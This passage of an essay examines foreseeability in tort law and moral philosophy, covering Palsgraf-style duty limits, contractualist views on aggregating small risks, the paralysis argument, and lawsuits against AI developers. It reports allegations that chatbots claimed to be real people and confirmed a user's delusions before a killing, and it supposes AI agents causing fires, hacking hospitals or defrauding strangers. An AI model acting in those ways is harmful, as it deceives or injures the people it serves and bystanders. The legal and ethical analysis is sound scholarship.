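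Judges usually defend these limits by arguing that unlimited liability would make useful activities too expensive. This argument is most convincing for auditors. The client pays them a fixed fee, but many lenders may use the audit without paying. If auditors had to insure against all of those lenders' losses, they might charge much more or refuse to audit risky businesses. Lenders can also protect themselves by making their own checks, asking for security or charging more interest. Strauss had no similar way to check a power grid, and Con Edison was very unlikely to stop selling electricity in New York because tenants could sue.

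The evidence for the feared consequences is also thin. After *Thing*, a lawyer for California's trial lawyers told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that nobody had ever demonstrated the predicted flood of lawsuits or rise in insurance rates. He had an interest in saying so, and a rule that bars claims makes it hard to know how many people would have sued without it. But the Eagleson opinion relies mostly on earlier judges' reasoning about insurance costs, and the majority in *Strauss* had no figures.

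If the main worry is the total cost, a legislature could limit the total instead of excluding some victims. The United States does this for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the industry must pay. Everyone hurt would have a claim, although each might receive less than the full loss. Courts can't easily create such a scheme. It also would not settle Allsop's worry about judges making climate policy, or the moral version of the problem, which arises even if nobody has to pay. For bodily injuries caused by gross negligence, though, Meyer's proposal seems fairer than the majority's rule in *Strauss*, because the company seeking protection from liability is usually in the best position to show that it needs that protection.

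## Tiny risks to very many people and the paralysis argument

Suppose an act gives each of the world's eight billion people a one-in-100-million chance of dying, for 80 expected deaths. If people owe care only to those whose risk passes some threshold, say one in a million, then the person who acts owes care to nobody, since each individual's risk is a hundredth of that. Without a threshold, that person owes care to all eight billion, but anyone who lights a bonfire also owes care to everyone its smoke could conceivably reach.

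A court could treat the population as one class and ask whether the act endangers anybody in it. It plainly does, since the chance that nobody dies is about e^−80 if the risks are independent, far below one in a billion billion billion. Applied to the total expected harm, the Hand formula would justify an expensive precaution.

Someone who wanted to avoid that result could divide the population into 80,000 towns of 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths in each town would be one thousandth, so a threshold of one expected death per class would protect no town. The whole population is the better class to use, because it contains everyone the act endangers. But, as in the example of the 60-cent precaution, adding up the risks shows that the act is careless, not that it wrongs any particular person.

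### Complaints before and after the fact

Contractualists such as R. Jay Wallace face this problem because they justify acts to people one at a time. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it can be justified to every individual, and nobody may add together several people's complaints to outweigh a stronger one. A terminally ill woman's claim to treatment therefore outweighs any number of claims to avoid a headache. It is less clear what complaint a person has when she faces only a chance of harm.

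Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposed judging each person's prospects before the act. A complaint about a risk of death is then a complaint about death, reduced in proportion to how unlikely the death is. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
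- Vaccine 2 gives every child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but cannot help 1,000 others, whom we can already identify by their genes.

With Vaccine 2 we should expect about 1,000 deaths, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000,000, or practically 1. If we give the eventual victims' complaints their full weight, as Scanlon originally did, we must choose Vaccine 1, because dying is much worse than losing the use of a leg. Frick prefers Vaccine 2. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child called Ann, and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8. Vaccine 2 then gives her an expected value of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it, and the same is true of every child. Frick would still reject Vaccine 3, since 1,000 known children could complain of certain death. According to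 Rüger, Scanlon has since changed his position and credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

The two approaches also disagree about the 80 deaths. If the act would also cure everyone in the world of a painful chronic illness, each person would gladly accept a one-in-100-million risk of death for the cure, so the act is permissible on Frick's view. On the after-the-fact view it is not, because somebody will die and a death is worse than the illness. A rule that strict would also rule out most roads and medicines. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes this as one half of a dilemma for contractualists. Those who count actual outcomes can hardly justify ordinary public policy, while those who count only expected outcomes may end up recommending the cost-benefit calculations they wanted to avoid.

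Now imagine that the act benefits only one man, who would otherwise lose a hand. He can complain of a certain and serious injury if we don't act, while each of the eight billion can complain only of a one-in-100-million risk if we do. If we compare complaints one by one before the act, we should save the hand even though about 80 people will die. The after-the-fact view avoids this terrible result, but it treats 80 deaths as no worse than one because it compares only the strongest single complaints.

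Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, uses a similar case against the before-the-fact view, weighing a trillion deaths against the loss of a single hand. Frick responds to such cases by arguing that fairness to individuals is only part of morality, and that we also have reasons to make people better off. Francis replies that these further reasons cannot simply add up all benefits, or we would sometimes have to prevent headaches instead of a death. An account of which benefits to add up and when would already settle the cases, making the comparison of individual prospects unnecessary.

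Francis's own proposal separates how much a claim weighs from whether it counts at all. A small chance of death gives a person only a small claim, but because death is at stake, we may add it to similar claims and weigh the total against someone's certain death. The eight billion small claims then amount to 80 deaths and easily outweigh the man's hand, though a billion headaches still would not outweigh a life. This seems to me the most sensible treatment of the 80 deaths, but accepting it means giving up the idea that an act is wrong only if one person has a strong enough complaint against it, so Cardozo could not have accepted the proposal as an account of negligence.

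### When nobody knows who will die

Rüger's main objection to Frick uses a version of Vaccine 3 in which tests have found exactly 1,000 children it cannot help, but a computer failure has erased their names. Each child's prospects are now as good as with Vaccine 2, so Frick has to allow the vaccine he had forbidden, even though it still cannot help the same children.

Rüger then imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose between two options. He can shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass and kill Zeta, who is inside, or he can shoot at the other 25 boxes, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the people inside, leaving them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. Any contractualist would save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage can expect a life worth 9.62 if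 the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then favours shooting at the weak box, but Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make a difference.

Frick has a point here, because all 26 hostages, if asked, would have a selfish reason to choose the single shot, unlike in the case where Zeta knows what will happen. The objection is harder to answer when the person choosing controls what he knows. He could make a forbidden act permissible by painting the boxes or declining to restore the database. Frick considers a vaccine for which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He thinks we may give the vaccine without testing because we can tell each child that there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to learn more about her, but that answer works only while the test remains expensive.

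Even if imposing the risk was fair, the 80 victims' families may feel that someone owes them something. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that before-the-fact contractualism has trouble explaining why victims of useful but risky activities should receive compensation. If the act was justifiable to everyone in advance, it is unclear what remaining complaint the compensation would address.

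An act with a one-in-100-million chance of killing everyone on Earth imposes the same risk on each person and also has 80 expected deaths, but it almost certainly kills nobody. According to Francis, many after-the-fact views treat complaints as small when it is unlikely that anyone will be hurt, so they treat this act as much less objectionable than one that kills 80 people for certain. Zameska describes a version that considers the full value of an outcome regardless of its probability. Under that version, the possible catastrophe counts heavily, but anyone whom an act has even the faintest chance of killing also has a full complaint about death, and nearly every act has some chance of killing someone.

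### The paralysis argument step by step

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2021, argue that a common view about harm leads to the same place. The view belongs to non-consequentialists, who deny that results alone make an act right or wrong. Most of them think it is worse to kill than to let die, and wrong to kill one person merely to save a few others. The argument runs as follows:

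1. Almost any ordinary act changes when some strangers conceive children, and therefore which people come to exist.
2. Those people will cause some deaths and prevent others, and the agent has no more reason to expect the one than the other.
3. The deaths that follow from her act are harms she does. If she stays at home, the deaths that follow are harms she merely allows.
4. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and preventing an equal harm does not make up for it.
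5. These distant effects are far larger in total than the effects she can foresee, so a foreseeable benefit cannot tip the balance.
6. She should therefore do as little as possible.

Step 1 depends on biology. A man's ejaculate contains about 200 million sperm, and a delay of milliseconds probably changes which one fertilises the egg. Hilary Greaves pointed out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that driving slightly alters many other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception once it has affected 700,000 days of people's lives, though on their assumption of one child per person, tens of thousands of days seem enough. They accept that a single trip to the supermarket may affect too few days, but they think it still carries a significant risk of changing a conception, and small changes to one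 day also alter the days after it.

The new people then drive cars. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand are fatal, so roughly one extra driver in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. But other drivers who would have killed somebody will never be born. Over the generations, MacAskill and Mogensen expect the deaths caused and prevented to reach hundreds, thousands and perhaps millions.

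To support step 4, MacAskill and Mogensen use a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. You are driving to save five people from the tide, and you can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you must not. The case shows that a benefit you bring about does not cancel an equal harm, or even a somewhat smaller one. MacAskill and Mogensen find no similar reason to favor benefits you bring about yourself. If you could use the last vial of a drug to save one person, or leave it for someone else who will use it to save five, you should leave it.

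They combine the steps in a thought experiment about a sealed box containing two enchanted dice. If you shake the box, you gain $1. A total below the average saves a life, and any other total kills someone. They expect non-consequentialists to refuse, and they think a trip to the supermarket is much the same gamble. The example is slightly biased against shaking, because a total equal to the average also kills. With ordinary six-sided dice, 21 of the 36 rolls would kill and 15 would save, though in the story nobody knows how many sides the dice have. But most people who believe in constraints on harming would probably refuse an even gamble too.

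Having a good reason to go out does not help. Suppose causing a death counts twice as heavily against an act as preventing one counts in its favour. An outing that causes 1,000 distant deaths and prevents 1,000 others then scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, so a trip for groceries would be justified only if the groceries were worth a thousand lives. Retreating to a bomb shelter in Utah would not avoid the problem, because buying it, travelling there and stocking it would have the same kind of distant effects.

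MacAskill and Mogensen regard paralysis as an absurd conclusion and want non-consequentialists to say which premise is false. Other philosophers had already argued that an absolute ban on seriously harming innocent people leads to paralysis as soon as there is any risk. In 2014, Nye made a related argument that the "butterfly effects" of chaos theory undermine weaker constraints too, including those that permit killing one person to save billions.

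### Effects beyond anyone's knowledge

The obvious reply is that nobody can be blamed for effects like these. James Lenman argued in a 2000 paper on consequentialism and cluelessness that people should ordinarily ignore consequences that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. Cardozo made a similar point when he remarked that human nature would have to change before people could meet a stricter standard.

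MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foreseeable" could mean here. It cannot mean certain, or we could endanger people freely as long as we were not sure to hurt them. Nor can it mean more likely than some fixed probability. Pressing a button might give you a modest benefit but carry a chance of killing one person that falls just below the cut-off. If you then learned that it had the same chance of killing a million people instead, you would obviously have to reconsider, so the cut-off must depend on how much harm is possible.

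This is a good objection to any fixed threshold, and the 80 deaths illustrate it too. But it does not show that the shopper is in the same position as the person at the button, who has evidence that pressing it is more dangerous than leaving it alone. The shopper has no such evidence about the distant effects of her trip, because for every way it might kill a particular person, she can imagine another way it might save him. Lenman's defenders could therefore drop the threshold and count an effect as foreseeable when the agent's evidence makes it more likely on one option than on another.

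Two further replies concern the route from the act to the harm. The first is that the shopper does not harm anyone if the harm results from another person's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen offer the counterexample of an arms dealer who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing that he will use them to murder civilians and that a competitor would otherwise make the sale. The second is that an agent does harm only if every link in the chain is of the right kind, as Fiona Woollard's theory requires, and that very long chains are likely to contain a link that is not. They answer with the example of a magician's box full of unknown machinery. If you press its button, knowing that someone in the front row will then die, you have killed that person, however strange the mechanism is.

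Both answers share a weakness, because the arms dealer knows what the dictator will do and the volunteer on stage knows who will die. These examples show that a person can do wrong by an indirect or incomprehensible route, which Cardozo also accepted, but not that she does wrong when the harm itself is beyond her knowledge.

### Acts that raise nobody's risk

Frick's approach suggests another reply to the paralysis argument. As far as anyone can tell, the distant effects of a trip to the supermarket are no more likely to harm any particular person than to benefit him, and the shopper is better off for having her groceries. The trip makes nobody's prospects worse, so it seems justifiable to everyone.

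MacAskill and Mogensen reject this with an example from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will disable the brakes whenever running over a pedestrian would save a larger number of patients. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. They think the town still may not use it, for the same reason that you may not run over the person on the path. They argue that the purchase would be just as wrong if the town wanted the ambulance only because it was efficient, or if all vehicles had to be self-driving, so its wrongness does not depend on the town using the AI to do what a human driver must not.

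I doubt that the ambulance and supermarket cases are alike. When the ambulance kills, it sacrifices a particular pedestrian in front of it to save its passengers. His prospects were good when the town bought the ambulance but are terrible when it fails to stop. Neither the shopper nor any device acting for her ever sacrifices her distant victims in this way.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends a version of this reply. Unruh argues that if an act does not raise anyone's before-the-fact risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Staying at home then has no advantage over shopping, and the paralysis disappears. The ordinary constraint still applies to pedestrians near the supermarket, whose risk the driver does raise, but she can respect it by driving carefully.

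Unruh's condition distinguishes the shopper from the person who causes the 80 deaths. The shopper's distant effects leave everyone's prospects roughly unchanged, while the other person's act makes eight billion people slightly less safe. The constraint therefore keeps its extra weight in the case of the 80 deaths, although each increase in risk is minute and we still need a way to add them up. On this view, if the enchanted dice were perfectly even and chose their victims and beneficiaries at random from the same population, rolling them would raise nobody's risk, and it would seem permissible to roll them for $1. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs another reply to the paralysis argument.

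### Staying still and living for the future

MacAskill and Mogensen also consider whether most of the supposed victims suffer any harm. On one common account, an act harms a person only if he would otherwise have been better off, so it cannot harm someone who would not otherwise have existed. They reply that many non-consequentialists reject this account. They add that, even if the account is correct, the people whom the act brings into existence will affect others who would have existed anyway, and it could take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owed their existence to the act.

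The last objection MacAskill and Mogensen consider is that staying still can also count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of somebody and you lie there until he suffocates, you have not merely allowed his death. Someone who stays at home also leaves a gap in the traffic, which changes who is conceived just as driving does. MacAskill and Mogensen find this objection harder to answer than the others, and are "not totally confident" that their argument requires immobility. They still think inactivity normally counts as allowing harm. If it doesn't, they suspect the argument would demand something almost as unattractive, such as living without plans or intentions.

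MacAskill and Mogensen favour escaping paralysis by acting for the sake of the very long-term future. Someone who works to prevent human extinction might do so much good that it outweighs all the harm her actions cause. They cite a calculation by Nick Bostrom that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. But this excuses only acts that serve that goal. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, Southan concludes that non-consequentialists must work "tirelessly" for the future, which may be little comfort to people who valued the flexibility of their view. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that result, and think non-consequentialists may have to stop complaining that consequentialism is too demanding.

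The escape may not work on their own terms. A longer human future will contain more murders, wars and accidents as well as more happy lives, and a person who made it possible would have caused those harms in the argument's sense. If causing harm counts for much more than conferring benefits, the good in that future has to exceed the bad by a wide enough margin. Someone who knows too little about the distant effects of her actions to justify a shopping trip may also know too little to tell whether it will. Unruh's reply is much less demanding and relies on fewer guesses about the future.

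### Agents who can predict the victims

Several of these replies depend on ignorance, but of different things. The shopper does not know whether the distant effects of her actions will do more harm than good, whereas someone who causes the 80 deaths knows he is doing harm but not to whom.

| Reply | What the agent must not know | Use to an agent who can name the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Distant effects are unforeseeable | Whether the act is more dangerous than its alternatives | None |
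| Nobody's prospects get worse (Frick, Unruh) | Who will be worse off | None, since the victims' prospects are plainly worse |
| Other people's free choices cause the harm | Nothing | Doubtful, because the arms dealer also knows what his customer will do |
| A link in the chain is of the wrong kind | Nothing | Doubtful, because the magician's volunteer knows who will die |
| The victims would not otherwise exist | Nothing | Some, but only for those victims |
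| Sitting still also does harm | Nothing | Some, since staying at home may have victims of its own |

A company with good statistics might know that its product will kill about 80 people without knowing who they are. It cannot claim that the harm was unforeseeable or that nobody's risk went up, but it can still use Frick's justification, that the product was worth the risk for each customer, if that is true. If the company could list the 80, it would lose that justification too, because those people would be in the same position as the children Vaccine 3 cannot help.

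An agent who could trace effects much further than we can would actually face the shopper's problem. Suppose she knew that leaving home at 8.00 would eventually lead to Ada's death and save Ben, and that if she stayed in, Ben would die and Ada would live. She could no longer treat the two possibilities as cancelling out, and a strict constraint on harming would tell her to stay in. But her foresight would also let her check what would happen if she left at 8.01 or took another road, and she might find a trip that kills nobody. She would risk paralysis mainly if she could see the harms but had no harmless alternative or could not see the benefits.

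Frick's remark about the expensive test suggests why an agent should not be able to avoid wronging anyone by choosing not to learn Ada's name, as she could on a view that judges everything by the agent's evidence. We can justify our ignorance to the people it affects when finding out would cost more than they could reasonably ask us to spend. An agent who could have identified the 80 at almost no cost, and chose not to, could not offer them that justification.

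## Who counts as a foreseeable victim in lawsuits against AI developers

AI companies often know more about the people their products might harm than the guards at East New York knew about Palsgraf. A chatbot company can store every conversation users have with its chatbot, and a car maker can store what its car's cameras detected before a crash. Plaintiffs use these records to argue that the company should have foreseen their injuries. What they have to prove depends on whether they were users, bystanders, or people attacked by a user. It also depends on where they sue, because American states disagree about whether courts should consider foreseeability when deciding duty.

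### A fourteen-year-old user

On Character.AI, people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old, had sexualised conversations there with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot, according to Fortune (2026), and died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages, that its characters insisted they were real people, and that Google's researchers had studied the dangers of the underlying technology.

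The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the negligence claim, arguing that they had no special relationship with Setzer. Florida law ordinarily imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide, though a hospital or other institution that takes someone into its custody may have one. Garcia conceded that the companies never had custody of her son but argued that their control over the app was enough. In May 2025 Conway found no authority for that argument, but she let the claim proceed under Florida's "foreseeable zone of risk" test.

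Kogan (1992) explained the test for duty in the Florida Supreme Court's opinion in *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation*. Thomas McCain was injured when his mechanical trencher struck a buried electric cable, and there was evidence that a power company employee had marked the spot as safe. An appeals court threw out the jury's award, reasoning that the company could not have foreseen the specific injury. The supreme court restored the award, holding that the appeals court had confused duty with proximate cause. A company owes a duty if its conduct foreseeably creates a general threat of harm to others. Whether it could have foreseen the specific injury is a question of proximate cause. The jury usually decides that question, although a judge can reject a claim for a freak accident.

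Kogan wrote that "the risk to be perceived defines the duty that must be undertaken", which is almost Cardozo's sentence, but he cited a 1912 Florida decision. The Florida test is looser than Cardozo's because it requires little detail about the risk. If the zone of risk at East New York contained only people whom a falling parcel might hit, Palsgraf was outside it. If it was enough that the push endangered other people generally, the railroad owed her a duty, but a judge could still have dismissed her claim because the injury was freakish.

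Conway applied the test to Character.AI in a few lines, reasoning that the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and could control that risk. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the companies had been careless or that the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. She also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that point, saying that the companies had failed to explain why words "strung together" by a language model are speech (Brittain, 2025).

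Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, concludes that foreseeability requires only that developers should anticipate harms such as addictive use or a greater risk of self-harm when they offer minors a humanlike chatbot designed to hold their attention. Developers need not foresee the exact sequence that leads to a particular teenager's suicide. Sayidali adds that a company's safety tests and internal research can be evidence that it should have foreseen such harms.

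This is a fair reading, but the ruling is weak support for a broad duty. Users are the easiest victims to foresee, because the company built the product for them. The harder question was whether Florida's usual rule about suicide should protect the companies. Conway did not explain why the zone-of-risk test overrode that rule, and an appeals court might have wanted an explanation.

No appeals court will review that ruling if the settlement holds. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit. Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings. Soon after Conway's order, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early victories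 like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, but also raised the possibility that such lawsuits would destroy the AI industry. The settlement leaves both predictions open, and families have since brought similar suits against Character Technologies and OpenAI.

### A couple beside the road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on and that McGee was bending down to look for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They were beside a parked car and were not using a Tesla product. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes *Benavides v. Tesla* as the first such Autopilot case with a third party as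 the victim.

The plaintiffs won on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. They argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not adequately warned of the system's limits. In Florida, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. The injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. But in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), the Florida Supreme Court extended this protection beyond buyers and users to foreseeable bystanders. A limit like Cardozo's can therefore apply even to a claim that does not depend on negligence.

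That limit did little to help Tesla, since anyone designing a car can foresee people beside a road. Cummings, an expert witness, examined video data from the car in the crash and concluded that it had detected a stop sign about 61 metres ahead, a pedestrian and another vehicle, but had neither warned McGee nor braked. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) allowed her to testify. Tesla maintained that no manufacturer's 2019 car had technology that could have prevented the crash.

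Whether Benavides was a foreseeable victim depends on whom Tesla should have expected its design choices to endanger when it made them, years before the car's software detected a pedestrian. The detection matters mainly as evidence about the design, because it suggests that the system had information it could have used to slow the car.

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim before trial (Stempel, 2025). According to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, Bloom ruled that Tesla did not owe the plaintiffs the direct duty this claim requires. The couple had not relied on anything Tesla said about Autopilot. They could still claim that Tesla had failed to warn McGee, because a better-informed driver might have kept his eyes on the road. Cardozo had drawn a similar distinction between dangerous objects and careless words in *Ultramares*.

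In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla had to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed.

The appeal is mostly about who caused the crash. Tesla blames McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, has urged the court not to create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Tesla could win on either issue without the court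 deciding that bystanders are unforeseeable.

### People whom users attack

A chatbot user may attack someone who has never used the chatbot or been near a device running it. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. In December, her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's delusions for months, including that his mother was spying on him and had tried to poison him. On what OpenAI knew, it alleges that the company cut short safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, over its safety team's objections.

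A Canadian lawsuit makes a more specific claim about OpenAI's knowledge, alleging that the company knew of a shooter's violent plans and warned nobody. The shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, most of them at a school, and the family of a girl wounded in the attack sued. OpenAI later said it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content and had considered telling the police, but decided the account did not show a credible and imminent threat.

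These are allegations, and Conway's ruling does not bind a court in California or British Columbia. Canadian courts also require a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, so foreseeable violence alone would not establish a duty there.

The leading American case on warning the victims of someone else's violence is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

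People ordinarily have no duty to control what others do. The California Supreme Court made an exception because of the therapist's special relationship with his patient. A therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning her or calling the police. The therapists objected that they could not reliably predict violence and that warnings would destroy patients' trust. The court answered that they needed only to exercise reasonable professional judgment, and that confidentiality must give way when it endangers others.

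The same court limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old boy the next day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood because the offender had not threatened an identifiable victim. Other courts have defined the duty more broadly. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), the Washington Supreme Court held that a psychiatrist's duty could extend to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named as targets.

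Foreseeing that somebody will get hurt is easier than knowing whom to warn. The boy in *Thompson* belonged to the group the offender had threatened, so Cardozo could have called him a foreseeable victim, but nobody could have identified him beforehand. *Adams* is closer to *Tarasoff*, since the alleged delusions were about one woman. But the estate would have to show that Soelberg's conversations revealed a danger to her, because a man can believe that his mother is spying on him without intending to hurt her. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a court might ask whether the shooter's messages indicated a particular school, though the police could have investigated without knowing who the victims would be.

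An identifiable victim may also matter less to the Adams estate because it alleges that ChatGPT made Soelberg more dangerous, whereas the therapist in *Tarasoff* had failed to stop a danger he did not create. California's highest court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a duty to protect requires a special relationship only when the defendant did not itself increase the risk. If the estate can prove that OpenAI's product increased the risk to Adams, it has a good argument for an ordinary duty of care. OpenAI could still argue that Soelberg's illness and his decision to kill were the real causes, much as the gun makers in *Hamilton* blamed the shooters.

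A duty to warn would also work differently for a company with millions of users than for a therapist with a few dozen patients. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. If an automated system detected 99 of them but wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless users, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms, and only about one warning in a thousand would be right. Reporting everyone it flagged to the police would expose many innocent people to investigation and might make the serious threats harder to find.

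These numbers are a good argument against requiring a company to report every alarming conversation, but they don't justify requiring no care. The company could assign trained staff to review the most serious cases and report a small number of them. Once an employee has read a user's messages and considered calling the police, the automated system's false alarm rate is also a poor excuse for doing nothing about that user. The remaining issue is whether the employee's decision was reasonable, which is a question of breach.

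### Defining the danger broadly

Abungu wants courts to stop examining the details of an accident when they decide whether an AI developer owed a duty. His proposal covers personal injuries from AI agents that act with little or no human oversight. Courts would keep their existing rules where foreseeability already favours injured people. Where judges now decide duty from the specific facts, they would instead treat broad categories of harm as foreseeable, including physical injury from an agent's malfunction, misuse or misalignment (its pursuit of aims the developer did not intend). They would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause.

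In one of Abungu's examples, an agent that controls household devices turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep and sets fire to something nearby. Abungu would not let the developer defeat the claim at the duty stage by arguing that nobody could have predicted the agent's decisions, because a fire from a malfunctioning home agent is a foreseeable kind of harm.

He justifies this by arguing that developers choose to build systems they cannot fully predict. They often give up interpretability, the ability to understand how a system reaches its decisions, for better performance. He thinks it would be unfair for them to escape liability because of unpredictability they engineered. A developer could reply that no interpretable system can yet do the same work. The developer still chose to release the opaque system, but whether that was careless depends partly on how useful the system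 is.

A more serious difficulty is that malfunction, misuse and misalignment cover nearly every way an agent could injure anyone, so the duty would exclude almost nobody and would in effect be Andrews's duty to the world. Deciding to build an opaque system may make a developer more blameworthy, but we cannot infer from that decision whom the system endangers. Abungu can answer that breach and proximate cause would still limit liability, as they do under *McCain*, and he wants to keep excluding truly outlandish harms. This is a good answer if the aim is to let more plaintiffs reach a jury, but it is less helpful to a developer that wants to know before releasing a product who might be able to sue.

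Gabriel Weil, who has argued for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI, would read foreseeability broadly when courts decide proximate cause, which comes after duty. As Abungu summarises his view, courts should hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that can break into computer systems, and the model shuts down a hospital's network by a method no engineer had considered. On Weil's approach, the novelty of the method would not protect the developer, because it should have anticipated a damaging break-in.

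This approach depends on how a court describes the general risk, much as Cardozo's rule depends on how a court describes the victim. If the risk is that "an AI system might hurt somebody", every injury is foreseeable and proximate cause no longer limits liability. Weil's defenders could respond by adopting the third Restatement's rule, which would count only the risks that made the developer's conduct careless. The hospital's patients could then recover, but a man who read about the attack and crashed his car in alarm could not. Judges would still disagree about closer cases, so whether a developer owes millions might depend on which court hears the case.

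Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for liability over foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind modern chatbots and agents. Many scholars prefer strict liability or product liability. He thinks negligence is better suited to systems with so many uses and takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. He objects that product liability focuses especially on consumers' interests. This focus led to an odd argument in *Benavides*, where the plaintiffs relied on what Tesla's customers would expect, although neither plaintiff was a customer.

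Courts usually restrict negligence claims for purely financial or emotional harm, as they did in *Ultramares* and *Thing*. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to such harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. If an AI agent tricked a stranger out of her savings, for instance, she might have a claim against its developer. He would also let a plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect. Plaintiffs would then not always need to identify the particular mistake in a developer's training or testing.

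The expanded duty revives Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability, because a single agent can deceive a million strangers. But Cardozo left Ultramares free to sue for fraud, and the law has long accepted that people who deceive others may have to answer to a large group of victims. The analogy is imperfect, since the developer may have been only careless even though its agent acted deceptively. A court could reasonably require strong evidence that the agent's conduct resembled fraud before making the developer pay for so many losses.

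Ramakrishnan himself raises a more troubling objection to relying on tort law. If a company's research into a danger can help plaintiffs prove that it foresaw the harm, the company has a reason not to do the research or publish it. Garcia's use of Google's internal studies shows why developers might worry. A developer can still be negligent if it didn't know about a danger that a reasonable developer would have known about, but a plaintiff will find that harder to prove if nobody has studied the problem. Letting plaintiffs rely on the model's behaviour would reduce the advantage of staying ignorant. Ramakrishnan does not think any change in liability rules would remove that advantage, so he also wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate the risks before anyone is hurt.

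## Whether an AI's rule against harm should stop at the people it foresees

In *Palsgraf*, the court decided whether a woman who was already hurt could collect money from a railroad. An AI system must apply a rule against harm before anyone is hurt, using only what it knows and what it can find out. A court can also consider facts nobody knew at the time, such as what the parcel contained. An AI system may therefore need a different rule for deciding whom to be careful about than courts use for deciding who can sue.

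The two opinions would have made almost no practical difference to the guards. Under either one, they should have steadied the man properly or made him wait for the next train, and they had no reason to think about Palsgraf, because Andrews also judged the push by dangers that people could see.

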